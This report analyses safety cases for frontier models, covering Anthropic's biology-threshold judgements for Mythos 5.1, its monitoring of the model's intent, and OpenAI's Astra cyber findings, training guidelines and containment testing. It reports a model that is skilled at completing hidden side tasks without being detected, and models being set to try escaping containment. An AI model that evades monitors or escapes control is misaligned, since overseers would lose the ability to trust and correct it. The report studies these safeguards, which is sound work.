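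Anthropic does not claim that Mythos 5.1 falls below the CB-1 threshold. It finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model crosses the threshold, and treats it as if it does. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Anthropic therefore bases its safety claim on controls, which include real-time classifiers, restricted access, payments to people who report jailbreaks, quick responses to new jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the weights. It judges that these measures make the risk low but not negligible. This is an output claim about a system, with the risk described in words rather than by a value of ε.

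Anthropic made the same two judgements about Claude Opus 5 in July. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5.5 also has the protections of a model with CB-1 capabilities.

The CB-2 judgement is an inability argument. Anthropic concludes, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this threshold, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. No expert who tested the model rated its help as equal to that of a world-leading specialist, and the biology experts gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4. In its review, MCNAIR points out how much the judgement depends on such human-run evaluations.

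Some of this evidence is less reassuring than the conclusion. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models on a plan to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from the experts, and the best team without an expert scored higher than one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and these experts were not world leaders, but the result suggests that the model can replace much specialist knowledge.

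The red team mostly used the earlier version without refusal training, which Anthropic notes may have been worse calibrated than the finished model. Poor calibration is one of the reasons for the CB-2 judgement. If the final model is better calibrated, the tests understated what it can do, and an inability claim based on them could make the model seem safer than it is.

Anthropic's card also addresses intent, mainly with evidence from behaviour, although it has a section on the model's internals. Monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. But the card reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The better a model is at this, the less a clean monitoring record shows about its intent. Anthropic takes the side-task result as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.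 It also now rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests increased its uncertainty.

OpenAI faced a similar question in August 2026 about its Astra model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Reuters reported OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" that Astra reaches the level OpenAI calls Critical. For an inability argument, OpenAI would have to show that nobody could get Critical-level performance out of the model. "Cannot rule out" means only that OpenAI can't show this, not that Astra is safe or that it has the capability, so preliminary evidence is enough to justify the statement. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept many training and testing jobs on hold until it had upgraded their security.

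OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, so it has to argue that the training itself is safe.

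OpenAI published guidelines on September 29, 2026 for making reinforcement learning safer, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. The guidelines combine training for good behaviour with containment and monitoring, so they mix a trustworthiness argument with a control argument. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It offered practices, such as attacking its own test environments to find gaps and keeping records that nobody can alter, rather than a finished argument. The guidelines don't cover deployment, so following them wouldn't establish any claim about replies to users.

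By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI wrote that it trains its frontier models without live internet access because it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research. To test the containment, it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape. Their failure to do so is evidence for a control argument only if they are really trying to get out, and even then it doesn't rule out that another attempt would succeed.
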